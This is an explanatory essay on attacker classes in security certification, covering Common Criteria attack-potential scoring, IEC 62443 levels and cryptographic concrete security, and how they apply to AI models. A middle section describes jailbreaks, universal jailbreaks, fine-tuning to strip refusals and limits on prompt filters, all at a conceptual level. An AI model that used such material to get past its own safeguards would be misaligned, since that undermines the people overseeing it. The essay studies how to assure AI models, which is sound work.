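# Attacker capability classes as bounded-adversary assumptions for AI models

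## What it means to bound an attacker

In security certification, an independent evaluator examines a product and vouches for how well it withstands attack. A careful evaluator claims resistance only up to a named class of attacker, defined by limits on time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment. Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating IT products, works this way, as does IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power stations. It is an open question whether anyone can assure AI models on the same terms, grading attackers by how many attempts they get, how much of the model they can see and whether they can retrain it.

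An *attacker class* is the set of all attackers who stay within stated limits on resources, skill, knowledge and access. A *bounded-adversary assumption* is the stated premise that no attacker who matters exceeds a given class. A buyer needs the product to resist that class and the assumption to be true. Testing the product can provide evidence of resistance, but it can't support the assumption, which is a judgement about who wants to break in and what they can spend.

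### Why testing supports only a bounded claim

A vendor might claim that no attacker succeeds, or only that no attacker of class A succeeds with probability above ε, a small number chosen in advance.

A claim that a system resists every possible attacker is usually false, because somebody could guess the password on the first try or bribe the engineer who holds it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) make the same point in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences for machine learning. An attacker without constraints could corrupt the model's stored numbers, so researchers have to restrict the attacker for a defence to be meaningful. Carlini and colleagues ask for a *threat model*, a statement of the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they write, a claimed defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. *Adversarial Alignment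 for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) uses a similar breakdown, describing an attack by the knowledge it needs, the constraints on it and the computation it takes.

No test could show that the unbounded claim holds, even if it is true. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, starts from the observation that people can see a system fail, but nothing they see establishes that an arbitrary system is secure. A year without incidents is equally consistent with a secure system and with one whose flaw nobody has found yet. If ten graduate students spend a month attacking a product and fail, that is evidence about attackers like them, but very little evidence about an intelligence service that can work on it for three years.

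The bounded claim gives the tester a population to sample from. Suppose 300 independent attempts, made the way members of class A would make them, all fail. If the true success rate were 1% per attempt, all 300 would fail only about 5% of the time, so the tester can say the rate is probably below 1%. This rough estimate concerns typical attempts, whereas the claim covers the best attacker in the class. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the gap with a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, but a determined adversary looks for exactly that case. The testers therefore have to come from the top of the class. They also have to know the defence and adapt to it, because Carlini and colleagues consider failed off-the-shelf attacks very limited evidence.

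A bounded claim also determines what counts as a refutation. One successful attack from within the class refutes the claim, whereas a break that needs more than A's resources does not, though it is still informative and may show that A was a poor choice. *Guarantees in Security* (2024), an essay on the philosophy of the field, treats such refutations as the normal way for security claims to improve and recommends revising the claims after each counterexample.

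Herley observes that if an evaluator wrongly assumes attackers cannot do something, the first successful attack reveals the error, but no observation ever reveals the error of wrongly assuming that they can. Applied to attacker classes, this means that a class set too low eventually leads to a breach, while a class set too high leads only to unnecessary spending on defenses. Assigned classes are therefore likely to rise over time.

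### Concrete security

Cryptographers make the clearest bounded claims. Earlier theorists settled for showing that no attacker limited to polynomial time could break a scheme, which describes what happens as keys grow without limit but gives no figure for any actual key. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) gave numerical bounds.

Bellare and colleagues define security through a game in which the attacker submits pairs of messages of equal length. A hidden coin flip determines whether the system encrypts the left message of every pair or the right one, and the attacker, seeing only the encrypted results, has to say which. The attacker's *advantage* is the probability of answering "right" when the answer is right, minus the probability of answering "right" when it is left. Random guessing gives an advantage of 0, and a complete break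 gives 1. The attacker has a limited running time t, a maximum number of queries q and a cap on the amount of encrypted text seen. In the full version of 2000, Bellare and colleagues explain that they count queries separately from time because obtaining genuine encrypted samples is usually harder than doing more computation. The scheme's security is the largest advantage that any attacker can have, as a function of these limits. Saying that this advantage is at most ε for a given t and q makes a bounded claim about an exactly defined class of attackers.

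A scheme's security depends on the attacker's budget and weakens as that budget grows. One example is cipher block chaining, a popular way to encrypt long messages with a block cipher, which is a keyed scrambler for short blocks of data. When the cipher is DES, which has 64-bit blocks, Bellare and colleagues bound the attacker's advantage by twice the weakness of DES itself plus about 1.5 × n²/2⁶⁴, where n is the number of blocks encrypted. For 34 megabytes of data the added term is about 1.4 in a million. For 34 gigabytes it is above 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. They also give an attack that has an advantage of about 0.3 at that volume even if the cipher is ideal, so the problem is not just slack in the proof. An engineer who wants to keep the advantage below a target ε can use the bound to calculate how much data to encrypt before changing the key.

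Such a bound comes from a *hardness assumption* and a proof. The assumption is that no attacker with time t and q queries can tell the block cipher, under a secret key, from a randomly chosen function with an advantage greater than some small δ. The proof shows that anyone who breaks the encryption would also break that assumption.

The proof is short for counter mode, which encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on and combines the results with the message. Suppose an attacker beats counter mode with advantage a. Now suppose the attacker plays the left-or-right game against counter mode built on a box that contains either the cipher or a truly random function. If the box contains a random function, each message block is combined with fresh random bits, so the encrypted text carries no information about the message and the attacker is right half the time. If it contains the cipher, the attacker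 is right with probability (1 + a)/2. Guessing "cipher" whenever the attacker is right therefore distinguishes the cipher from a random function with advantage a/2. By assumption, nobody can do this with advantage greater than δ, so a is at most 2δ.

Nobody has proved the assumption about the cipher. Bellare and colleagues take their values of t and q from the cipher's estimated strength against codebreakers, an estimate based on people having tried and failed to break it. So cryptography also rests on an empirical assumption, but the proof confines all the doubt to one small, public, exactly specified object that the whole field can attack.

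### Language models and their safeguards

A *large language model* is a program that computes a likely continuation of a text, one fragment (a *token*) at a time. Its output depends on its *weights*, billions of numbers that training sets using vast amounts of text. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. Many commercial developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text and get text back. The developer can then count queries, keep logs and close accounts. Other developers publish the weights, after which they can't do these things to people who run their own copies.

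*Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples, which changes the model's weights. Some providers sell it as a service on models they host, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do it privately. A customer may use it to make a model write in the house style, but an attacker may use it to stop the model from refusing any request.

*Safeguards* are measures that stop a model from helping with misuse. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe a typical set for a hypothetical developer: training the model to refuse, running classifiers (smaller models that flag harmful text) on inputs and outputs, checking customers' identities, banning accounts, and paying people who report vulnerabilities. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets past the safeguards and draws out harmful content. A *universal jailbreak* does this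 for nearly any harmful request. Clymer and colleagues define it as a procedure, automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into a version the model answers as if it had no safeguards.

### Why a model has no such bound

A security proof needs a statement to prove. For encryption, the statement is that a bounded attacker can do little better than guess which of two messages, left or right, was encrypted. For a language model, it would have to be something like "no harmful output", but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers mostly leave that judgement to another language model. Developers also don't construct a language model step by step, as designers construct a cipher mode. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, note in *Vulnerabilities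 of Connectionist AI Applications* that developers of neural networks choose the data and the training method, which determine the behaviour only indirectly, and that this makes formal verification "at least extremely difficult". That paper predates chat assistants, but five years later Rando and colleagues reviewed the main kinds of defence for language models and found none whose security anyone could quantify formally.

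Bounded-attacker claims about AI models also lack a hardness assumption. Breaking counter mode would show that the underlying block cipher is weaker than the field believed, but jailbreaking a model overturns no such belief, because the model's refusal did not depend on a well-studied problem.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) proves a guarantee against an attacker who can see the whole model but can change at most R tokens of a given prompt. The defence takes a majority vote over an ensemble of results, and no change within that limit can flip the verdict. This is the wrong bound for misuse, because a person who wants help with a weapon has no original prompt to stay close to. Rando and colleagues explain that the limit worked better for image classifiers because an attack on a picture of a cat is interesting only if the picture still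 looks like a cat, so a cap on altered pixels makes sense. A harmful answer is harmful whatever the prompt looked like, and they conclude that for jailbreaks there are "no meaningful bounds on adversaries". That conclusion is about bounds on the input, not the limits on queries, access and time that a certifier would use.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) comes closer to the form of concrete security. It concerns SmoothLLM, a defence that alters characters of the prompt and pools the resulting answers. The original certificate for SmoothLLM assumed that an attack always fails once k or more characters change. In tests with two known attack methods, success rates fell exponentially rather than dropping abruptly to zero, so the new certificate assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε. This assumption is more realistic, but the guarantee holds only for attacks that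 behave like the measured ones, and attackers have an incentive to find others.

Hardness assumptions have helped the attacker where this field has used them. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that screen prompts before they reach a model. Assuming that time-lock puzzles exist (messages that nobody can open without a set amount of computation), they prove that for some language models, no filter can tell hostile prompts from innocent ones if it runs significantly faster than the model. The theorem is about models built for the proof, and Ball and colleagues grant that these may behave in contrived ways. It therefore does not show that any particular company's filter fails, but it rules out a general proof that an external filter significantly faster than the model is enough.

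### Measurement in place of proof

A developer can estimate a product's resistance to attack by paying a *red team*, a group of people or automated systems, to attack it. In the procedure of Clymer and colleagues, each member tries to get a fixed set of harmful requests answered, and the developer plots the number answered against the hours spent. The result is used in place of a proof, and its validity depends on the red team being at least as good as the attackers it represents. Clymer and colleagues explicitly require members to be more competent on average than the novices of concern, with competitive resources and good incentives.

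A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writer breaks one large claim ("this assistant does not raise the risk above threshold T") into smaller claims, each of which a test or an expert can address. Clymer and colleagues' condition on the red team is one of those smaller claims, and a critic can challenge it without disputing the others.

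Engineers who combine parts from different suppliers often use an *assume-guarantee contract*, a promise that a component has a stated property as long as its surroundings meet stated conditions. For example, a chip maker might guarantee correct results as long as the supply voltage stays within a given range. A bounded security claim works the same way: the condition is that the attacker belongs to a given class, and the property is resistance to attack. The product may also resist stronger attackers, but the supplier doesn't promise that it will.

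### Attacker, attack and protection

A grade can describe the attacker (who they are and what they have), the attack (how much effort it takes to carry out), or the protection (what its designers built it to stop). People often confuse the three, but Clymer and colleagues keep them separate. Their attacker is a "novice" with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They measure the attack in hours spent evading safeguards, and the protection is the list of safeguards itself.

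The grades can change independently. Suppose a skilled group spends two months finding a universal jailbreak and then posts it online. Novices are no more skilled than before, and the developer has not changed the model's weights. But novices can now copy in a minute an attack that took experts two months to find, so a certificate that the model resists novices is out of date.

Some researchers doubt that defences should be graded by how much effort it takes to break them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study that broke seven published defences for image classifiers, warns that if an attack takes one second against one defence and ten seconds against another, robustness has not increased. This is right for those numbers, since any attacker who has one second has ten, but it does not hold for every gap. A longer encryption key only makes exhaustive search slower,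 and cryptographers rely on it because the search then takes more time than any attacker has. Extra effort counts when it puts the attack out of reach of the attacker class in question. Lengthening a jailbreak from one day to two probably doesn't do that for any class.

Common Criteria evaluators score an attack by the effort it takes, called its *attack potential*, and compare that score with the level the product claims to resist. Under the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), they need not test whether weaknesses are exploitable by attacks that require more than the claimed potential. IEC 62443 instead rates the protection in *security levels*, from SL 1 to SL 4, and defines each level by the kind of violation, and so the kind of attacker, that the protection should stop.

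## How Common Criteria scores the effort an attack needs

An evaluator calculates attack potential by adding points for five factors: how long the attack takes, how skilled the attacker must be, how much they must know about the product, how much access to it they need, and what equipment they use. More points mean a harder attack. The rules are in an annex to Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the handbook that evaluators follow.

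The *target of evaluation* is one exact version of a product in one exact configuration. Its developer writes a *security target*, a document listing the security requirements that the developer claims the product meets. These include a level of AVA_VAN, the Common Criteria family of requirements for vulnerability analysis. The levels run from 1 to 5, and at each level the product must resist attacks up to a certain attack potential. The evaluator looks for a working attack that requires no more than that potential.

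### The five factors

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0; a week 1; a fortnight 2; a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two, three, four, five and six months; longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unnecessary or unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none (no points: the attack cannot be carried out) |
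| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time is the time an attacker needs to find the weakness, develop a way to exploit it and keep up the attack. The evaluator estimates it for the worst case. Any attack that takes more than six months gets the maximum of 19 points, whether it takes seven months or seven years.

Expertise means general skill, not knowledge of the specific product. A proficient person is familiar with how this type of product behaves. An expert also knows the underlying algorithms, protocols and hardware, and the techniques for devising new attacks. Several proficient people still count as proficient. "Multiple experts" applies only when separate steps of the attack need strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. A team of experts in one field scores 6 points, the same as a single expert.

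Knowledge of the target measures how closely the developer guards the information an attack needs. The developer shares restricted information with other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement, keeps sensitive information within particular teams, and limits critical information to a few individuals. Evaluators normally treat knowledge of an open-source design as public, or at most restricted.

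The window of opportunity measures how much access the attack requires, taking into account the risk of detection. Access is easy if the attacker needs less than a day and fewer than ten samples of the product, and moderate if they need less than a month and fewer than a hundred samples. It is difficult if they need a month or more, or at least a hundred samples. The number of samples matters mostly for hardware, because an attempt to break into a device may destroy it.

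Standard equipment is whatever an attacker can readily get, including simple attack scripts from the internet. Specialised equipment, such as power analysis tools or a few hundred PCs linked over the internet, takes some effort to acquire. Bespoke equipment may need special production, be subject to distribution controls, or be very expensive.

### From points to a verdict

Suppose an attack takes an expert (6 points) a month (4 points). The expert needs documents that the developer shares only under a non-disclosure agreement (3), less than a day's access to fewer than ten samples (1), and tools that anyone can download (0). The total is 14. The evaluator looks this up in a second table:

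| Points | Attack potential needed | AVA_VAN levels the product can still meet | AVA_VAN levels it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | none | 1 to 5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1 and 2 | 3 to 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 1 to 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | 1 to 4 | 5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | 1 to 5 | none |

The bands grade the attack, and one worth 14 points is Moderate. A product that falls to it resists attackers only up to Enhanced-Basic. AVA_VAN.3 requires that level of resistance, so the product meets AVA_VAN.1 to 3 and fails 4 and 5. In a Common Criteria example, a developer claims AVA_VAN.5 and an attack worth 21 points succeeds. That attack needs High potential, so the product resists attackers only up to Moderate and the assessment fails.

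The evaluator lists possible attack scenarios, scores each on paper, and runs penetration tests where the analysis needs confirmation. The evaluator then checks every scenario that works against the second table. The product fails if even one contradicts the claimed level, so the successful attack that takes the least effort decides the outcome. Evaluators don't have to carry out every attack in full. They often estimate what exploitation would take and record their reasons, but they can't stop at a promising partial result. For example, an evaluator who has recovered a few bits of a secret key has to consider how an attacker would get the rest.

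The top level, AVA_VAN.5, also covers attacks only up to a limit. An attack that needs critical knowledge (11), an expert (6), two months (7), easy access (1) and standard equipment (0) scores 25 points. That is Beyond High, so a product can be vulnerable to it and still satisfy AVA_VAN.5. An intelligence service that recruits one of the few people who know the design could presumably carry out this attack.

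AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 require resistance to the same Basic attacker. At level 1 the evaluator surveys for vulnerabilities, and at level 2 the evaluator also carries out an independent but unstructured analysis. Common Criteria combines these levels with other requirements, such as those on design documents and testing, into seven *evaluation assurance levels*, EAL1 to EAL7. According to the summary in the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025), EAL4 includes AVA_VAN.3, EAL5 includes AVA_VAN.4, and only EAL6 and EAL7 include AVA_VAN.5. A product certified at EAL4 without extra requirements could therefore still be vulnerable to the 14-point attack above.

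### Trading one factor for another

Under Common Criteria, attackers can substitute one factor for another to some degree, such as skill or equipment for time. Where they can, for the exploitation phase the evaluator considers the combination that takes less effort.

Adding up points fixes how much of one factor can make up for another. In the example, replacing the expert with a proficient attacker removes 3 points and extending the work from one month to two adds 3, so the total is still 14. But a proficient attacker may not be able to do in two months what an expert does in one, and might never find the weakness. This is less of a problem than it could be, because the evaluator is supposed to score routes that actually work and doesn't have to infer one from another. The trade-offs still matter when two different routes are compared with the same threshold, and nothing in the methodology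 shows that 3 points of skill and 3 points of time are equally hard to obtain.

The relation between skill and equipment can also change after the evaluation. A more skilled attacker can usually make more use of equipment, but Common Criteria allows for an exception where someone else has built a tool that takes little skill to run and distributed it freely. Exploiting the same weakness then scores fewer points.

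### The pass-number example

Common Criteria works through one attack on a system where users log in at terminals with a pass number of four to six digits. The system rejects any number with a repeated digit and any consecutive run, such as 7, 6, 5, 4. Nobody controls who uses the terminals or for how long.

The evaluator assumes the worst case, in which the user picks only four digits. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 four-digit numbers with no repeats, and excluding the seven rising and seven falling runs leaves 5,026. A terminal locks for an hour after the sixth failed attempt, but the count of failures resets after five minutes. An attacker who enters five numbers every five minutes never triggers the lock and gets 60 guesses an hour. Finding the right number takes 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours, and trying the whole list takes about 84 hours.

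Common Criteria then gives the attack a total of 1, scoring it as the work of a layman who takes days and has easy access, standard equipment and no knowledge of the product. The printed points seem to add up to 2, one for a time between one day and one week and one for easy access. The total would be 1 if the access counted as unlimited, which would suit unguarded terminals, but the example lists it as easy. Even "easy" is questionable, because that level means less than a day of access and the average attack takes 42 hours. Moderate access would raise the score to 5.

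Common Criteria also describes the score of 1 as not rated because it falls below Basic, yet in the printed bands Basic starts at 0. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's latest corrections, issued in October 2025, fix wrong cross-references in the annex but do not change the points, the bands or this example.

Careful readers of the same rules can score even this very simple attack at 1, 2 or 5 points. The difference doesn't affect the verdict, because a product with a working attack at any of these scores fails every AVA_VAN level.

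Changing the lockout rule to limit attempts can raise the score substantially without lengthening the pass number. Suppose the system accepted only five guesses a day for each user. The average search would then take about 503 days, which earns 19 points for time. With unlimited access, the total is 19, the top of the Moderate band. If the attacker has to keep returning to a watched terminal for more than a month, access counts as difficult and adds 10 points, bringing the total to 29, which is Beyond High. Those 10 points depend on whether the evaluator counts the long wait only as time or also as access. Common Criteria describes the two factors as related but has no rule against counting the same delay twice.

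### Opportunity and motivation

Common Criteria excludes an attack whose window of opportunity is "none", meaning that the attacker can't get enough access to the product where the customer uses it. This can happen when an attack on a key takes two weeks but the owner changes the key every week, or when an attack will very probably destroy the device and the attacker can get only one. Regular patrols can also rule out an attack that needs two undisturbed weeks. Common Criteria doesn't accept the patrol argument for products that attackers can reach over a network, or whose physical surroundings the evaluator doesn't know.

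"None" therefore depends on the customer's premises and habits as much as on the product. If the customer stops changing the key every week, the attack becomes possible again even though the certified version has not changed.

Common Criteria describes attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but it gives motivation no points. The handbook explains why motivation is hard to score. It might indicate how likely an attack is, but nobody can turn it into a probability except at the extremes. It might reflect the value of what the product protects, but that value is subjective. Or it might indicate how much skill and money an attacker is willing to commit, which the other factors already cover.

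Motivation matters earlier, when someone chooses the level to claim, and this is where the bounded-adversary assumption enters a Common Criteria evaluation. Whoever writes the security target, or a *protection profile* (a set of requirements for a whole category of products), lists the attacks that must not succeed and scores each one. The highest score sets the minimum level. If that score is Moderate, the writer can claim AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. Leaving out a well-funded attacker results in a lower minimum, and the evaluator's tests will not correct that choice.

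The basic sum also leaves out luck, although an evaluator may justify a different rating if an attack relies on an unlikely coincidence. It handles combinations of weaknesses poorly. Several weaknesses may each look hard to exploit, but if one makes another easier to exploit, the evaluator may have to give the product a lower overall rating.

### Residual vulnerabilities

A *residual vulnerability* is a known weakness that needs more attack potential than the claimed level covers. The evaluator records it and the product still passes. At AVA_VAN.1 and 2, weaknesses that need Enhanced-Basic potential or more are residual. The threshold rises to Moderate at AVA_VAN.3, High at AVA_VAN.4 and Beyond High at AVA_VAN.5. The 14-point attack described earlier is therefore an acceptable residual vulnerability at AVA_VAN.3 but prevents certification at AVA_VAN.4.

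Under the rules of the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security, evaluators need to list only the residual vulnerabilities one band of attack potential above the one the product was tested against. A report on an AVA_VAN.2 product lists weaknesses that need Enhanced-Basic potential and may leave out those that need Moderate. The Swedish body reasons that evaluators typically won't recognise the very hard ones as potential vulnerabilities. This is a sensible way to save work, but a short list of residual vulnerabilities is therefore weak evidence about what a stronger attacker would find.

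The Swedish body also says that if 30 days have passed between the vulnerability assessment and the final version of the evaluation report, the evaluator should search the public databases again and consider anything new that applies.

### The European Union's levels

The EU has written attacker classes into law through Article 52 of the Cybersecurity Act (European Union, 2025), which sets three assurance levels for certified products and services. The "basic" level covers known basic risks. A "substantial" evaluation aims to minimise the risk from "actors with limited skills and resources" and must at least include a review for publicly known vulnerabilities and tests that the security functions work. A "high" evaluation addresses state-of-the-art attacks by "actors with significant skills and resources" and must include penetration testing to assess resistance to skilled attackers.

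The Act doesn't score attacks with points. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which set up the European scheme EUCC, connects the Act to Common Criteria. Certificates at AVA_VAN.1 or 2 are "substantial", and those at AVA_VAN.3, 4 or 5 are "high". EUCC has no "basic" level and doesn't let manufacturers assess their own products. A "substantial" certificate covers resistance to attackers with Basic attack potential, so the terms are easy to confuse.

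The mapping is also rather lenient at the lower end of "high". At AVA_VAN.3, a product has to withstand attacks worth up to 13 points. An attack by an expert who works for a month with documents obtained under a non-disclosure agreement scores 14 points, so it can succeed without contradicting the certificate. An expert surely has significant skills, and a month is not long, so a buyer who relies on the wording of Article 52 may expect more than AVA_VAN.3 delivers. The label on a certified product has to show the AVA_VAN level next to the assurance level, and the AVA_VAN level is more informative.

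The European Commission normally lets certifiers award the two top levels, AVA_VAN.4 and 5, only to products in a technical domain with agreed evaluation methods or in a category with a listed protection profile at that level. Other products can receive these levels only in exceptional cases, after the national authority approves the proposed evaluation method. According to a recital to the scheme, two technical domains were in wide use at these levels. One covers smartcards and similar devices, which have their own scoring rules. Before certifying that a new kind of product resists strong attackers, a certifier therefore needs an agreed method for attacking it.

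Scoring continues while a certificate is valid, normally for no more than five years. Under the scheme's rules as of January 2025, a holder who learns of a possible vulnerability must analyse its impact and, where applicable, recalculate the attack potential. If the flaw isn't residual and the holder can fix it, they propose a remedy and the certification body reviews the certificate. If they can't fix it, the certification body withdraws the certificate. For a residual flaw, the holder only has to monitor whether changes in the product's environment make it exploitable.

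In December 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) amended the scheme's provisions on keeping certificates valid as products change. The following month, the European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) proposed replacing the whole Act.

### How much the numbers can bear

Common Criteria describes its point values as "not mathematically proven" and offers the table as a guide only. Evaluators may need to adjust the values for the technology and the environment, with guidance from the authority that oversees the evaluation.

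Evaluators may also choose values between the printed ones. If an attack needs twenty samples, the handbook suggests a value between 1 and 4 for access. If the developer has altered a publicly available design, knowledge of it can score anywhere from 0 to 3, depending on how much the evaluator thinks the changes matter. That freedom is reasonable, but a small disagreement about one factor can decide the certificate. In the 14-point example, an evaluator who gives the restricted documents 2 points instead of 3 gets 13, and the product loses AVA_VAN.3 and with it the EU's "high" level.

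José Francisco Ruiz Gualda, an evaluator, raised a different objection at a Common Criteria conference in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch* (2009). He contrasted laboratories, which have limited resources and varying skill, with outside attackers, who are experts without those limits. He pointed to a passage of the methodology under which evaluators at AVA_VAN.1 and 2 need not know particular conference papers or detailed university theses, though attackers may know them. He argued that the gap is widest for products in public use, because anyone can get a copy and study it. He expected laboratories to do better in restricted environments, where access and inside knowledge are harder to get.

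His slides are brief, contain no measurements, and are 17 years old, but the mechanism he described is plausible. If evaluators overrate the difficulty of an attack, they classify the vulnerability as residual, and the developer has no reason to fix the product.

Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, repeat in *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification* (2026) an older criticism that the evaluation methodology is too generic, abstract and subjective. Under EUCC, somebody has to decide whether each newly published vulnerability that applies to a certified product is residual. Researchers published about 40,700 vulnerabilities in 2024 alone, so the three would like a program to make the initial assessment.

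Their proposal derives attack potential from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is widely used to rate the severity of software flaws. The part of a CVSS rating that measures how easy a flaw is to exploit is the product of a constant, 8.22, and four values that reflect whether the attacker can attack over a network or must be physically present, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires, and whether a user has to do something. The result runs from about 0.12 for the flaws that are hardest to exploit to about 3.89 for the easiest.

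Malacario and colleagues took 20 vulnerabilities that the agency's laboratory had found in various devices. They used ratings from a single evaluator because different evaluators may interpret the factors differently, which tends to support the charge of subjectivity. They first fitted a regression line to the ratings. It matched the evaluator's band in 12 of the 20 cases, but it could never produce a High rating. They then drew a straight line that gives the hardest possible flaw 24 points and the easiest 0. It also matched in 12 cases, and it underestimated four of the others and overestimated four.

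This is weak evidence, because it rests on twenty cases from a single evaluator, and even perfect agreement would show only that the formula reproduces that person's judgement. The CVSS inputs also contain little information about some Common Criteria factors. Malacario and colleagues found no practical direct match for the window of opportunity, because it depends on where the customer uses the product. Attack potential also leaves out how much harm a successful attack would do, which they note Common Criteria always assumes to be at its maximum. They conclude that the method needs a larger dataset and a better curve, and they would like a user guide to make evaluators' ratings more consistent.

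They also regard overestimating attack potential as the less serious error, because at worst an evaluator will check a flaw that turns out to be residual. Under the Common Criteria rules, overestimating is the more serious error because it makes a flaw look residual when it isn't, so nobody fixes it. Underestimating leads only to an unnecessary check. They may have swapped the labels, since elsewhere they attach the danger of missed flaws to errors "by excess". Either way, four of the 20 flaws were misjudged in the dangerous direction, two of them by two bands if the labels are right, or all four by one band if they are not. Anyone automating this step would have to make these dangerous errors very rare before worrying about overall accuracy.

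## How IEC 62443 grades protection by type of attacker

The International Society of Automation (ISA) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the IEC 62443 series of standards. A plant owner using it decides what kind of attacker each part of the plant should withstand, looks up the security functions listed for that grade of protection, and buys or builds a system that has them. Part 3-3, *Industrial communication networks* (IEC, 2013), lists the functions for whole control systems, and Part 4-2 lists those for components, such as a single controller or a network switch.

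### The four levels

Part 3-3 separates the levels by the attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation. ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview from ISA's cybersecurity alliance, sets them out like this:

| Level | Violation to protect against | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | casual or coincidental | – | – | – | – |
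| SL 2 | intentional | simple | low | generic | low |
| SL 3 | intentional | sophisticated | moderate | specific to control systems | moderate |
| SL 4 | intentional | sophisticated | extended | specific to control systems | high |

SL 1 hardly involves an attacker. It covers accidents, such as an operator who opens the wrong screen and changes a setting in another part of the plant. There is also an SL 0, which means no requirements at all. (The five levels that RAND, a research organisation, proposed for protecting AI model weights also go by "SL", but they are a different scale.)

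The four properties rise together from level to level, so an attacker who is strong in some and weak in others doesn't fit any single level. A dismissed engineer, for example, may know the control system thoroughly and badly want to damage it, but have only a laptop. The engineer's skills fit SL 3, the motivation fits SL 4 and the resources fit SL 2. A Common Criteria evaluator would add up points for the engineer's attack, but a plant owner using IEC 62443 has to choose a level by judgement.

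The definitions are also vague. They give no sum of money or number of months for "moderate" or "extended" resources, so two owners can consider the same criminal gang and choose different levels. They include the attacker's motivation, which Common Criteria does not score. Motivation is reasonable to consider when an owner is deciding which attackers to worry about, but it can't help anyone decide whether a product meets a level, because a password check works the same way against a bored attacker and a determined one.

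### Zones and the three uses of a level

Owners set levels separately for different parts of a plant. They divide it into *zones*, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and *conduits*, which are groups of communication channels that connect the zones. Part 3-2, which covers risk assessment, puts business computers in a different zone from control systems. It also requires or recommends separating safety equipment, wireless devices, temporarily connected devices and devices that connect over outside networks. Dividing the plant limits how far an intruder can get from one entry point.

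A level can describe a goal, a product or an installation. The *target level* (SL-T) is what the owner wants for a zone, based on a risk assessment. The *capability level* (SL-C) is what a product can provide when properly integrated and configured, without help from other equipment. The *achieved level* (SL-A) is what the zone reaches in operation.

Setting a target level means assuming a limit on the attacker's capability. An owner who sets a target of SL 2 for a zone, for example, assumes that nobody with sophisticated means will attack it. Under IEC 62443, the owner of each site makes this choice and knows more about who might attack that site than the writer of a Common Criteria security target or protection profile, who makes the choice for every customer at once.

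A product certificate covers only the capability level. According to ISAGCA, the ISASecure programme certifies that systems and components can meet the requirements and that the supplier follows a secure development process. As of June 2025, ISASecure was still developing a programme for assessing working sites.

### Seven values instead of one number

The standard groups its requirements under seven *foundational requirements*, and a zone has a separate level for each. The zone's security level is therefore a *vector*, an ordered list of seven values. IEC's background page about the series gives (3,3,3,1,2,1,3) and (2,2,2,0,1,1,0) as possible vectors for a zone where confidentiality matters little but other things matter a lot.

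Suppose a water company has a zone that controls chemical dosing. The company sets the first of these two vectors as the zone's target, but the zone's old controller reaches only the second.

| Foundational requirement | What it covers | Target | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | establishing who or what is connecting | 3 | 2 |
| Use control | limiting what each user can do | 3 | 2 |
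| System integrity | preventing unauthorised changes | 3 | 2 |
| Data confidentiality | preventing disclosure of information | 1 | 0 |
| Restricted data flow | dividing the network and limiting traffic | 2 | 1 |
| Timely response to events | recording and reporting violations, and acting on them | 1 | 1 |
| Resource availability | keeping essential functions running | 3 | 0 |

The controller meets the target in only one row. The owner may still be able to keep the controller, because IEC doesn't require every component to reach the target if the zone as a whole does. *Compensating countermeasures*, which are protections elsewhere in the system, can make up the difference. According to IEC's background page, this matters most in existing plants, where old equipment can stay in use for many years.

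The integrator, the company that assembles the system, could route all remote connections through a gateway that requires a second proof of identity and restricts each user to certain commands. A server could compare the controller's program with a stored copy and raise an alarm if they differ. A firewall could block unnecessary traffic and message floods before they reach the controller, and a workstation could keep backups of the controller's settings. Whether these additions close every gap depends on the detailed list for each row. If they do, and the integrator documents them, the achieved vector equals the target even though the controller hasn't changed.

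The achieved level then depends on the controller's surroundings. Anyone who opens the cabinet and plugs a laptop into the controller bypasses the gateway and faces only the controller's own level 2 authentication, so the owner has to keep the cabinet locked.

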